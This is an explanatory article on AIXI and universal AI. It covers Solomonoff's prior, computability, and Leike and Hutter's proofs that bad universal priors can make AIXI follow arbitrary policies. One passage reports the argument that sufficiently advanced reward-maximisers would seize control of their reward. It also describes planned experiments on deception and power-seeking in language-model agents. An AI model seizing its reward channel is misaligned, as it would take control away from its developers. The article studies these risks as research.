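# Open problems in universal AI, reflective oracles and the grain of truth

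## What is AIXI, and why is it studied for AI alignment?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It begins with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, considers every computable hypothesis about them, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s with decision theory. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers treat it as a limiting case of machine intelligence. The field around it is called universal AI.

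Much of the work in that field is about ways the ideal fails. AIXI's behaviour depends on what it expects before it has seen anything, and some starting beliefs make it perform very badly. Its hypotheses don't include any world that contains another AIXI, so it has no sound way to reason about an equally capable agent. A third problem is how closely a computer could approximate AIXI. All three problems depend on a few definitions.

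### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each next action after any history, and an environment gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. Together they determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept, given what came before it.

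Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets and whose observations are camera and sensor data. A human supervisor might supply the reward.

Most work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) simplifies the problem by assuming that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and often also that the agent can get from any state back to any other. AIXI's setting drops both assumptions. The next percept can depend on the whole history, and the environment may contain traps, situations from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. The setting still makes the artificial assumption that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess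 program but not for a robot that somebody can unplug.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a prior, which gives each possible environment a starting weight. The idea is easiest to understand for a predictor, which takes no actions and forecasts the next bit in a stream from the bits it has seen.

Fix a universal machine, in effect a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and halts. A string of a million 1s has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. Solomonoff's prior applies this measure to hypotheses. A hypothesis ν is a program that assigns probabilities to strings, and it gets the weight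 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit halves the weight. The language has to satisfy one condition, that no complete program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of the infinitely many weights at or below 1. The prior's probability for a string x is then the weighted average

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

M(x) is also, up to a constant factor, the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of coin flips instead of a program.

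Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about the stream. "Always 1" has weight 1/8, as if its shortest program had three bits, and "fair coin" has weight 1/4, as if its shortest program had two. (Real programs would be longer, but small numbers keep the sums easy.) Before any data, the odds are 2 to 1 for the coin. If the first five symbols are all 1s, "always 1" gave that outcome probability 1, so its score stays at 1/8, though a single 0 at any point would reduce it to 0 permanently. The coin gave the five 1s probability 1/32, so its score falls to 1/4 × 1/32 = 1/128. The odds are now 16 to 1 for "always 1", and the predictor would put the chance of a sixth 1 at about 97%.

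A third hypothesis, "five 1s and then 0 for ever", has a ten-bit program and so a weight of 1/1024. It fits the data as well as "always 1" does, so only the prior favours "always 1", by 128 to 1. A different universal machine would give a different ratio, though switching machines changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A predictor eventually sees enough data to outweigh this difference, but the difference is more serious for an agent that can enter a trap, a state it cannot recover from.

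Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose that only three programs have output beginning with 00: one of weight 1/4 that prints 00 and nothing more, and two of weight 1/8 each that go on to 000 and 001 respectively. The probability that the output begins with 00 is 1/2, but the probabilities of 000 and 001 add up to only 1/4, because the first program never prints a third symbol. Probabilities like these form a semimeasure, in which the probability of a string is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions, whereas an ordinary probability measure requires equality. For an agent, the missing probability amounts to a chance that the world ends and no further reward follows.

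No algorithm can filter out all the programs that stop printing, because deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever print again is a form of the halting problem. The mixture restricted to programs that print forever is well defined, but Leike proves that for some universal machines no program can compute approximations that converge to it. Solomonoff instead rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. This preserves the ratio between the forecasts for 0 and 1, but makes the result harder for a program to approximate.

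### Why a mixture learns

A mixture dominates a hypothesis if its probability for every string is at least a fixed positive fraction of the hypothesis's probability. Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable hypothesis, for an almost trivial reason. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every string x.

Suppose a deterministic program with complexity K generates the data, and the predictor always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, M had assigned the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the sequence so far at least halves. Dominance keeps that probability from ever falling below 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times, and the predictor makes at most K mistakes over the entire infinite sequence.

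Random data need a different accounting, because even somebody who knew the true probabilities would guess wrong some of the time. Let E be the number of mistakes that this informed predictor should expect up to some date. Building on bounds by Hutter, Leike shows that Solomonoff's predictor should expect no more than

K · ln 4 + √(2 · E · K · ln 16)

additional ones. With K at 100 bits and E at a million, the excess is under 24,000, or about 2.4%, and the percentage keeps shrinking as E grows. What nobody can get from the theory is a timetable. On a computable sequence M's forecasts do approach certainty, but more slowly than any function a program could calculate.

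These guarantees hold only if the predictor starts by giving the true hypothesis positive weight, because a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and Leike uses the phrase as a synonym for dominance.

### How AIXI chooses an action

To get from a predictor to an agent, let each hypothesis ν be an environment, which assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions taken. The mixture, usually written ξ, has the same form as before:

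ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions).

From it one obtains ξ(e | h, a), the probability of the next percept e after history h and action a. Bayesian updating is already inside this number, since environments that predicted the history badly contribute little to it. AIXI is the policy that does best in ξ, as if the mixture were itself the true environment. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, slightly simplified, AIXI takes after history h the action a that maximises

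Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) · r + γ · V(h a e) ]

where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and V(h), the best value obtainable from h onwards, is the maximum of this same expression over a.

The bracketed term is the value of one percept, which combines the reward that comes with it and the value of the position it leaves the agent in. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor (1 − γ) scales the total so that value always lies between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its action but not the percept, so the rule takes a maximum over actions and an expectation over percepts, written as the sum over e. Since V contains the same expression one step later, the full rule alternates without end between maximising over an action and averaging over the percept that follows. It resembles the search tree of a chess program, with averages in place of the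 opponent's moves.

For example, suppose an agent can either press a button that always gives a reward of 1/2 or pull a lever. In one environment the lever always gives 1, in another it always gives 0, and each environment has probability 1/2. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Pressing the button forever has value 0.5. Pulling the lever once gives an average reward of 1/2 and reveals which environment the agent is in. The agent then either keeps pulling (value 1) or returns to the button (value 0.5), for an average value of 0.75. This plan is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, which is more than 0.5, so the agent pulls the lever. It explores without an added curiosity bonus because the later maxima in the formula already include the value of acting on what it learns.

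If the generous lever's probability were below 1/11, however, pulling would be worth less than 0.5. The agent would press the button, learn nothing about the lever, and face the same calculation at the next step, so it would never pull. Dominance does not prevent this because, as Leike stresses, the mixture's value estimates become accurate for the policy the agent follows but may stay wrong indefinitely for actions it never tries.

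*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all environments using the universal prior's weights, though AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment. This form of optimality holds almost by definition, and how impressive it is depends on how much one trusts the weights.

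### Three grades of computability

Some of the quantities above are much further from a working program than others, and three terms mark the distances.

A number is estimable if a program can compute it to any precision requested in advance. For example, the value of a simple, fully known policy in a simple, fully known environment is estimable. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a program can compute the value to within 0.01 from those 44 steps alone.

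A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing approximations that converge to it, even if there is no way to compute how close each one is. M(x) is the standard example. We can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but we can never rule out that some slow program will add more.

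A number is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it, even if nothing indicates when they have converged. An example is the probability used to predict with Solomonoff's prior M. The probability that a string x continues with a 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). A program's estimates of M(x1) and M(x) only increase, but the ratio of these estimates can rise and fall many times before it settles. Leike regards limit-computability as the least one should ask of an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer can at least approximate anything limit-computable. AIXI as defined is not limit-computable, but versions of it that are optimal to within a small margin are.

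M is not estimable. If it were, a program could build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most 0.6 (0.5 would leave no room for rounding error). M's probability for the first t symbols would then be at most 0.6^t, which shrinks towards zero. But because a program generated the sequence, dominance keeps that probability above some fixed positive number, which is a contradiction. Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable itself, and the same problem is worse when agents have to predict one another.

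### The case for AIXI as a model of advanced AI

People worried about real AI systems study AIXI even though no one can build it. An older wiki entry, *AIXI*, calls the agent "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning that it is unrealistic but hard to do without once the cases become complicated.

Cole Wyeth makes a more specific argument for studying AIXI. In July 2026 he founded AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit, with Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. Wyeth provisionally takes what he terms a "modest stance", that no model simpler than AIXI can express what makes a superintelligence hard to align. The group sees the central problem as teaching an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. This problem can't be posed in textbook reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that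 the agent can recover from any mistake and so can learn by trying everything. AIXI's environments include worlds with traps, where some mistakes are permanent and an agent has to generalise correctly about things it must never try. In addition, any very capable agent that reasons by Bayes' rule needs a wide prior and something to maximise, which already makes it much like AIXI.

AIXI Labs also makes the bolder claim that agents which learn continually from reward over long horizons will converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. The founders admit that this claim needs more rigour. They are unsure, for example, how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves, how limits on computation interact with the preference for simplicity, and how an ideal predictor should turn its semimeasure into a proper probability measure.

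Some support comes from the theory of language models. Genewein and colleagues describe training a large model to predict internet text as a resource-bounded approximation to universal compression, which is closely related to Solomonoff's prediction. Adding planning and search to such a predictor would supply the rest of AIXI's design. Their report is hardly an independent endorsement, since Hutter and Wyeth co-wrote it, but it describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive and acknowledges that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

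AIXI Labs plans to work out risks and safeguards for variants of AIXI, where proofs are possible, and then apply the most promising results to agents built on language models. One starting point is Michael Cohen's work on safety guarantees for conservative versions of AIXI. In a possible test bed, which the group calls MC-AIXI-LLM, a language model would propose the available actions and write programs that score outcomes. According to a job advertisement from AIXI Labs, experiments would test whether risks predicted by the theory, such as deception or power-seeking, show up in language-model agents under realistic conditions. The advertisement also says that the new recruit would help build the experimental side essentially from scratch, so the transfer from theory to practice is still only planned.

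The sharpest objection came from a commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement, who granted that one can plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI but saw little reason to think that the systems people train, with the methods they use, form such a sequence. AIXI solves the problem of maximising reward given a history, whereas in practice developers use reward as a signal to bring about behaviour they want. The difference hardly matters for a game-playing program too weak to cheat, but it matters a great deal for stronger agents. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne had earlier argued that sufficiently advanced reward-maximisers would seize control of the reward. The commenter found this unsurprising, because the problem those agents solve doesn't treat reward as a signal of what developers want.

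On this view, the right model is an assistance game, in which a helper tries to serve a person whose wishes it has to infer. The commenter argued that developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes because that combination conveys their wishes tolerably well, and that they will move to longer horizons only if the new methods also convey their wishes tolerably well. The commenter asked to see a series of agents, each better than the last at assistance games, in which the final agent suddenly ignores the signal as AIXI would.

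Nobody from AIXI Labs answered this comment directly, but the founders came closest when replying to another reader, who worried that the research might help to build dangerous agents. They said that language models are the best known approximation to AIXI and that they want a theory of what such models do. They added that they would not advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. They thereby concede that the resemblance is partly a matter of choice, but they don't say whether ordinary commercial training makes models more like AIXI anyway.

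The objection seems strong against the convergence claim, which so far has little evidence, but weaker against the modest stance. A helper in an assistance game still needs a prior over what the person wants and how they behave, and a bad prior can mislead it just as badly. The person is also adapting to the helper, so each has to predict someone who is predicting them. The mathematics of priors and mutual prediction mostly does not depend on how AIXI interprets reward, although results about agents that take over their own reward do.

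## Can a universal prior make AIXI behave badly?

Yes, a prior can give positive weight to every computable environment, as the definition of a universal prior requires, and still make AIXI follow almost any policy chosen in advance, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), fifteen years after Hutter introduced AIXI. They describe their results as entirely negative.

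### Why a predictor tolerates a change of machine

Every universal prior depends on a choice of universal machine, but this does little harm to prediction. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K mistakes on a computable sequence, and switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, c, so the limit rises by at most c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the same fact in terms of probabilities, with M under one machine always lying between two fixed positive multiples of M under the other. Theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant, and the theorems they prove hold for every choice.

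The constants can be large, though. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which concerns predictors trained to imitate Solomonoff's, shows that changing the machine can alter a hypothesis's share of the total weight by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a billion billion when c is 30 bits. But the factor does not grow with the length of the data, so the data eventually outweigh it. The predictor's guesses do not affect the data, and each new symbol tests all the hypotheses at once.

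An agent's percepts, by contrast, depend on its actions. Two environments may agree about everything that happens while the agent keeps to its current policy, and disagree only about what would happen if it deviated. Its percepts then provide no evidence for one environment over the other, so their relative weight never changes from its prior value. If that weight is also why the agent doesn't deviate, the agent is stuck, like the one that never pulled the lever.

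A prior with this defect is easy to design, because the definition requires only that each environment have some positive weight. If we scale all the weights in a universal prior down to 5% of their original values and give the remaining 95% to one environment of our choice, the result is still universal. It corresponds to a programming language that has a very short command for the chosen environment and needs a few extra bits at the start of every ordinary program.

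### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first construction applies to an AIXI with a finite lifetime, meaning its discount function gives no weight to rewards after some step m. For any such m, there is a universal prior under which all policies are equally good.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal machine U and define a new machine whose programs begin with a mask of m bits, one for each step of the agent's life. The new machine swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the mask has a 1, and leaves it unchanged where the mask has a 0. After the mask comes an ordinary program for U, which receives the resulting actions and produces the percepts.

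The effect is easy to check when the agent's lifetime is one step. Let p be a program for an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. The new machine has two versions of p, one with mask 0 and one with mask 1, and the second gives the reward for action 0 instead. Both versions have the same length and therefore the same weight, so each action has an expected reward of 1/2. The same cancellation happens for every other program, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

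Longer lifetimes work the same way, because each step has its own mask bit. An agent that deduces from its first reward whether the machine swapped its first action has learned nothing about whether it swapped the second. With more than two actions, the mask rotates them instead of swapping them. AIXI's actions throughout its life then depend only on its tie-breaking rule, which a programmer could have chosen arbitrarily.

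This construction is less alarming than it looks. Every program on the new machine is longer than m bits, so for a lifetime of a million steps, even the simplest environment takes more than a million bits to describe. A predictor using this machine would also do badly, because with K larger than m, a guarantee of at most K mistakes rules out nothing in the first m symbols. The mask also has to match the agent's lifetime, because if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer assumed, its actions matter again from step m + 1.

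### The dogmatic prior

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, needs neither a finite lifetime nor enormous programs. It makes AIXI follow a chosen policy by assigning a high probability to going to "hell", an environment that gives a reward of 0 for ever, after any departure from the policy. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for ever is called "heaven".

Write V(π, ξ, h) for the expected value of following policy π after history h, if the mixture ξ were the true environment. The theorem starts from any computable deterministic policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any threshold ε greater than 0. There is then another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After every history h in which the agent has so far acted as π would, and for which

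V(π, ξ, h) > ε,

the next action of π is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The threshold applies to the rewards the agent expects under the original mixture ξ, not to the rewards it would actually receive. The policy must be computable because the proof constructs environments that check whether the agent's actions follow it, and these environments must belong to the class.

Leike gives the clearer version of the proof in his thesis. He pairs every environment ν with a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent acts as π would, and gives a reward of 0 from the first deviation onwards. He then divides the prior weight of each pair so that the original keeps a share ε and the copy gets 1 − ε. (Some of the originals are themselves copies of other environments, which changes the bookkeeping but not the argument.) Every environment still has positive weight, so the new mixture ξ′ is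 universal.

While the agent follows π, the two members of a pair assign the same probability to every percept. Evidence can shift weight from one pair to another, as in ordinary learning, but it can't shift weight within a pair. The originals together therefore always hold a share ε of the total, and the copies hold 1 − ε. As long as the agent continues with π the copies make no difference, and following π is worth V(π, ξ, h), which by assumption is more than ε. If the agent deviates, the copies pay 0 and the originals pay at most 1, so deviating is worth at most

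ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

The agent therefore follows π. The 2015 paper reaches the same conclusion with a single hellish environment that imitates the whole mixture ξ, but that proof works only if the class of environments contains ξ.

A small example has the same structure. An agent has a lazy action that gives reward 0.1 per step in both possible worlds. Its prior puts 0.95 on a world in which any other action leads to reward 0 for ever, and 0.05 on a world in which any other action leads to reward 1 per step for ever. The expected reward per step is 0.1 for being lazy and 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for deviating, so the agent is lazy. Both worlds give the lazy action the same reward with certainty, so observing it never changes the odds from 19 to 1. If the agent is in fact in the second world, it never learns this and gives up nine tenths of the available reward for ever.

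The trap does more of the work here than the pessimism. Suppose that the agent could go back to being lazy after one disappointing try, with the odds as before and a discount factor of 0.9. A single try would then be worth

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.136,

which is more than 0.1, so the agent would try it and learn the truth. In this version a chance of little more than 1% that deviating pays would be enough to make the agent experiment. When the mistake is permanent, the chance has to exceed 10%.

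A false hell has to imitate the real world closely to have this effect. The online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* opens with the example of an agent that expects a tiny reward for outputting 0. A commenter objected that this agent would notice as soon as the reward failed to arrive, and offered instead the example of an AIXI that only prints "I am stupid". Its hell returns exactly the observations and rewards that a standard universal prior would predict for an agent printing that sentence, so no observation can count against the false hell.

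The same commenter considered getting the agent to change its behavior by giving it zero reward until it expects less than ε from carrying on. It would then have almost nothing to lose and would try something else. This may fail in practice if ε is small enough, because an occasional stray reward, such as one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, could keep the agent's expectations above ε. Another participant suggested making AIXI ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a billion, but that wouldn't help because the dogmatic prior gives hell a high probability.

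If the agent discounts the future, ε can be chosen so that the condition on expected value holds for as long as rewards matter much, as a corollary shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps matter little. There are only finitely many histories up to that length, because the sets of actions and percepts are finite. After each of them, π still has positive expected value, because ξ always assigns some probability to better rewards later. So ε can be set below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies π for 44 steps whatever happens, even if every reward is 0, and its value differs from that of π by less than 0.01 in every environment, computable or not.

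If the agent has a finite lifetime, π need not be computable either, because a finite table can hold all the actions it would ever take. In that case, for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI behave badly even when the real task is easy. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, which is above a small threshold, so a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow that policy, even though guessing by coin flips would earn an average of 1/2. On a row of slot machines, such a prior can make AIXI always pull the same arm, which can be any arm with a nonzero average payout.

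The construction fails for an agent that cares only about the very next reward. Threats about later rewards don't affect such an agent, so it succeeds at the prediction task. The construction also fails if the prior covers only environments in which every state stays reachable from every other, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. But such a prior excludes traps, and a universal prior includes them by definition, so AIXI can still act to avoid a hell that doesn't exist, even when its actual environment is harmless.

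### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a third bad prior, this one for AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of limited length and running time. Each program outputs actions and an estimate of its policy's value. AIXItl accepts a program only if it can find a proof, in some fixed formal system, that the program never overestimates this value. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate.

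Leike uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system. Let q be a program that lists the consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, q never halts. Leike defines a new universal machine that works like the old one, except that at step k of the interaction it first runs q for k steps and, if q has halted, outputs a promised value of 2. Values lie between 0 and 1, so 2 is always too high.

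Because q never halts, the new machine does exactly what the old one does. Its programs have the same lengths and outputs, and the prior is numerically the same. But AIXItl only uses a program if it has a proof that the program never overestimates its expected future reward. On the new machine, such a proof would also establish that q never halts, which amounts to proving within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. No program qualifies, whatever the limits on program length, running time and proof length, so AIXItl has nothing to act on.

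Arithmetic can prove that the two machines agree at any particular step, but not that they agree at all steps. Switching to another formal system that cannot prove its own consistency would not help. Unlike the dogmatic prior's failure, this one comes from AIXItl's requirement for proofs and not from the weights, which are all as they should be. It is therefore a problem with AIXItl's design more than with universal priors. AIXItl is also vulnerable to the other two constructions.

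### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Before these results, the case for AIXI as an ideal rested on several optimality theorems. Hutter proved one of them in 2002, showing that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. AIXI has this property under every universal prior, including the dogmatic ones, which already suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement.

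Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality rules out no policy. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then some rival policy would do at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to differ, so there is a history after which they choose different actions. Some environment replays the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption.

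Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each policy has some that favor it. A program for one needs to contain only a finite history and a single action, so the environment is computable even when π is not. The environment is also very simple, with finitely many hidden states, so the same argument works in much smaller classes of environments. Leike's thesis extends the result to policies that choose their actions at random.

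### The Legg-Hutter intelligence score

A second claim for AIXI is that it has the highest possible intelligence, by a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal score of a policy π is its value in each environment, weighted by the universal prior and added up:

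Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

This sum is the expected value of π in the mixture ξ before its first action. AIXI maximises this value, so it has the highest possible score by definition, as Genewein and colleagues also note. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 because heaven and hell are both computable and both have some weight. An agent that uses the same mixture to minimise its reward gets the lowest score.

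But AIXI gets the top score only if the examiner uses the same universal machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter prove that for any machine used for scoring, there is another machine whose AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They store the first k actions of the reward-minimising twin in a table, with k large enough that later rewards hardly affect the score. A policy that follows the table and then repeats one fixed action is computable and scores almost as low as the twin. A dogmatic prior for this policy then makes AIXI imitate it.

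One can also leave AIXI unchanged and make it score badly on a test of general intelligence by changing how the test weights environments. Let a₁ be the first action that AIXI takes under its own prior. Give 99.9% of the test's weight to an environment in which a₁ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, gets nearly the maximum score under some choice of the universal machine that sets the weights.

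Critics had anticipated part of the 2015 results. Bill Hibbard pointed out in 2009 that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends on the choice of machine. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that, for any single environment, a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its value there. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but the same paper listed freedom from subjective criteria among the measure's advantages. The 2015 results make it hard to defend both statements.

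*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. The choice of machine determines which ones fall within that limit, so a designer can change the result by rearranging only a small part of the list of environments.

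Leike's thesis shows that two further criteria, Bayes optimality and Hutter's balanced Pareto optimality, are equivalent to maximal intelligence and so depend on the prior in the same way. Hutter had written in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that every known optimality result for it is either trivial or dependent on the choice of prior. AIXI still earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, but so does a dogmatic AIXI that prints "I am stupid".

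### How contrived are the bad priors?

The theorems show that bad universal priors exist, but not that they are common or that someone choosing a programming language for ordinary reasons would probably end up with one. Leike and Hutter deliberately built machines that produce such priors, and they call these machines unnatural. To make AIXI follow a policy, they had to write that policy into the machine, which nobody designing a general-purpose language would do by accident.

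A little experimental evidence suggests that ordinary machines give sensible results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the intelligence score into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple universal machine based on the minimal programming language BF. They accepted that problematic machines exist and called the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. But the first machine they tried gave reasonable results, and several small modifications of it gave qualitatively the same ones. They describe this as one data point. The test also only ranks practical agents, and a machine could rank those sensibly and still give AIXI a prior that keeps it from exploring.

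Participants in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* mostly shared the intuition that a language such as C++, without any special additions, would avoid the problem, but they admitted they had no proof. One of them thought the situation was worse, because for every language there are environments in which the resulting AIXI fails, so a computable adversary could always defeat it. This is true but isn't specific to AIXI, since someone can design a world that sends any given deterministic agent to hell for its first action.

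A better reason for concern is that a bad machine can be close to a good one. Leike and Hutter measure the distance by the number of extra bits that one machine needs to run the other's programs. With a threshold of 0.05, a dogmatic machine can run every ordinary program with 5 extra bits. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, an ordinary machine needs a description of the dogmatic one, which consists mainly of descriptions of the ordinary machine itself, the policy and the threshold. This is short for a policy as simple as "always do nothing". The indifference prior is much easier to spot, because its machine needs m extra bits for every ordinary program, whereas the machine behind the Gödel prior needs none. So a constant that a theorist of prediction would ignore can determine how an agent behaves throughout its life.

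Because of these results, anyone who relies on AIXI's good behaviour has to justify the particular prior. Before 2015 one could hope that universality alone was enough, as it is for prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside one another, still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

An ideal agent shouldn't necessarily be free of this sensitivity. Some readers of the theorem felt that the frightened agent was doing nothing wrong, given what it believed. One remarked that a person with such a prior would be unlikely to experiment with suicide, which is good, but also unlikely to question a frightening taboo, which is bad. Another participant imagined two theories of physics that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would distinguish them but would destroy the universe if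 the first theory were true. Refusing to run it would be prudent if the first theory were true and dogmatic if the second were, so the decision has to depend on how probable the agent considered the first theory before it observed anything.

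## Can AIXI's dependence on its prior be removed or made safe?

AIXI's dependence on its prior can be only partly removed or made safe. An agent that explores enough will eventually do well whatever universal prior it starts from, but exploring may well destroy it if its world contains traps. A cautious agent that learns from a trusted mentor can avoid the traps, but its safety then depends on the mentor. The simplest remedy would be to start with the right universal machine, but nobody has found it.

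### A natural universal machine

If strange programming languages cause the trouble, the obvious response is to rule them out. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. The modest version of the problem is to list the properties a good machine should have and prove that some machine has all of them, while the ambitious version is to find a single best machine.

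Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the choice of machine, which can greatly change a string's probability. If s is the record of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Another machine could print s if its input begins with 0, and otherwise drop the first bit and run the rest on the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

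Müller's idea was that strange machines are hard to imitate. The strange machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of s to imitate the strange one. After reading a random bit, a universal machine may behave like a different machine, and each further bit may change it again. This gives a random walk among machines, which skips bits after which the machine would no longer be universal. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, averaging over all machines with those shares as weights would give a prior that favours none of them arbitrarily. A dogmatic machine would presumably get a small share, because an ordinary machine needs many more bits to imitate it than it needs to imitate an ordinary machine.

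But the walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so a walk that enters the sequence may never leave it. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set, and renaming all the output strings by a computable rule gives another set that is just as good. Müller argues that this freedom to rename strings will defeat every other attempt to eliminate machine-dependence. He doesn't prove that, and the modest version of Hutter's problem could still have a solution.

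Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary machines give roughly similar priors. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) reports how often programs in several models of computation produced each short string, and some of the resulting rankings were similar, especially for the most common strings. For an agent, though, the machines would also have to give similar predictions about what would follow actions it never takes.

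### Correcting a bad prior with early data

A bad prior would matter less if a few well-chosen observations could repair it. Wyeth has posed the open problem of when a short sequence of observations brings the posterior of one universal machine close to that of another. He wants to know whether a good "curriculum" can make up for a poor starting machine.

The bias from Müller's strange machine is easy to remove. A predictor that uses this machine puts more than half its weight on s, but the first symbol that differs from s eliminates that hypothesis and leaves exactly the ordinary machine's forecasts. A dogmatic prior is harder to correct because its false hells match the true environment as long as the agent obeys the dogmatic policy. The curriculum would therefore have to include departures from that policy. If a teacher chose the agent's actions for a while and departed from the policy,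 the agent would see that no hell followed. But a prior could equally favour an environment in which hell follows the first departure after step 1,000, and a teacher who stopped at step 1,000 would never have tested it.

### Asymptotic optimality

Another approach is to accept any prior and require the agent to overcome it in the end. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment μ in the class, the gap

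V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

shrinks to zero as the history h grows. Here V*(μ, h) is the best value that any policy could obtain in μ from h onwards. The comparison starts from wherever the agent now is, not from where it could have been.

Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails this test under every universal prior, and Leike gives the proof in his thesis. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other begins an excursion that gives no reward. The excursions get longer over time, so that each takes up nearly all of the future the agent cares about. If AIXI kept going on excursions, its value at the start of each would approach 0, and it would come to predict this correctly. But it always gives the true environment some weight w, so it expects at least w/2 from staying put and must eventually stop going on excursions. Now consider an environment that is identical up to that point,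 but in which any later excursion leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI still stays put, and gets 1/2 for ever when it could have had 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

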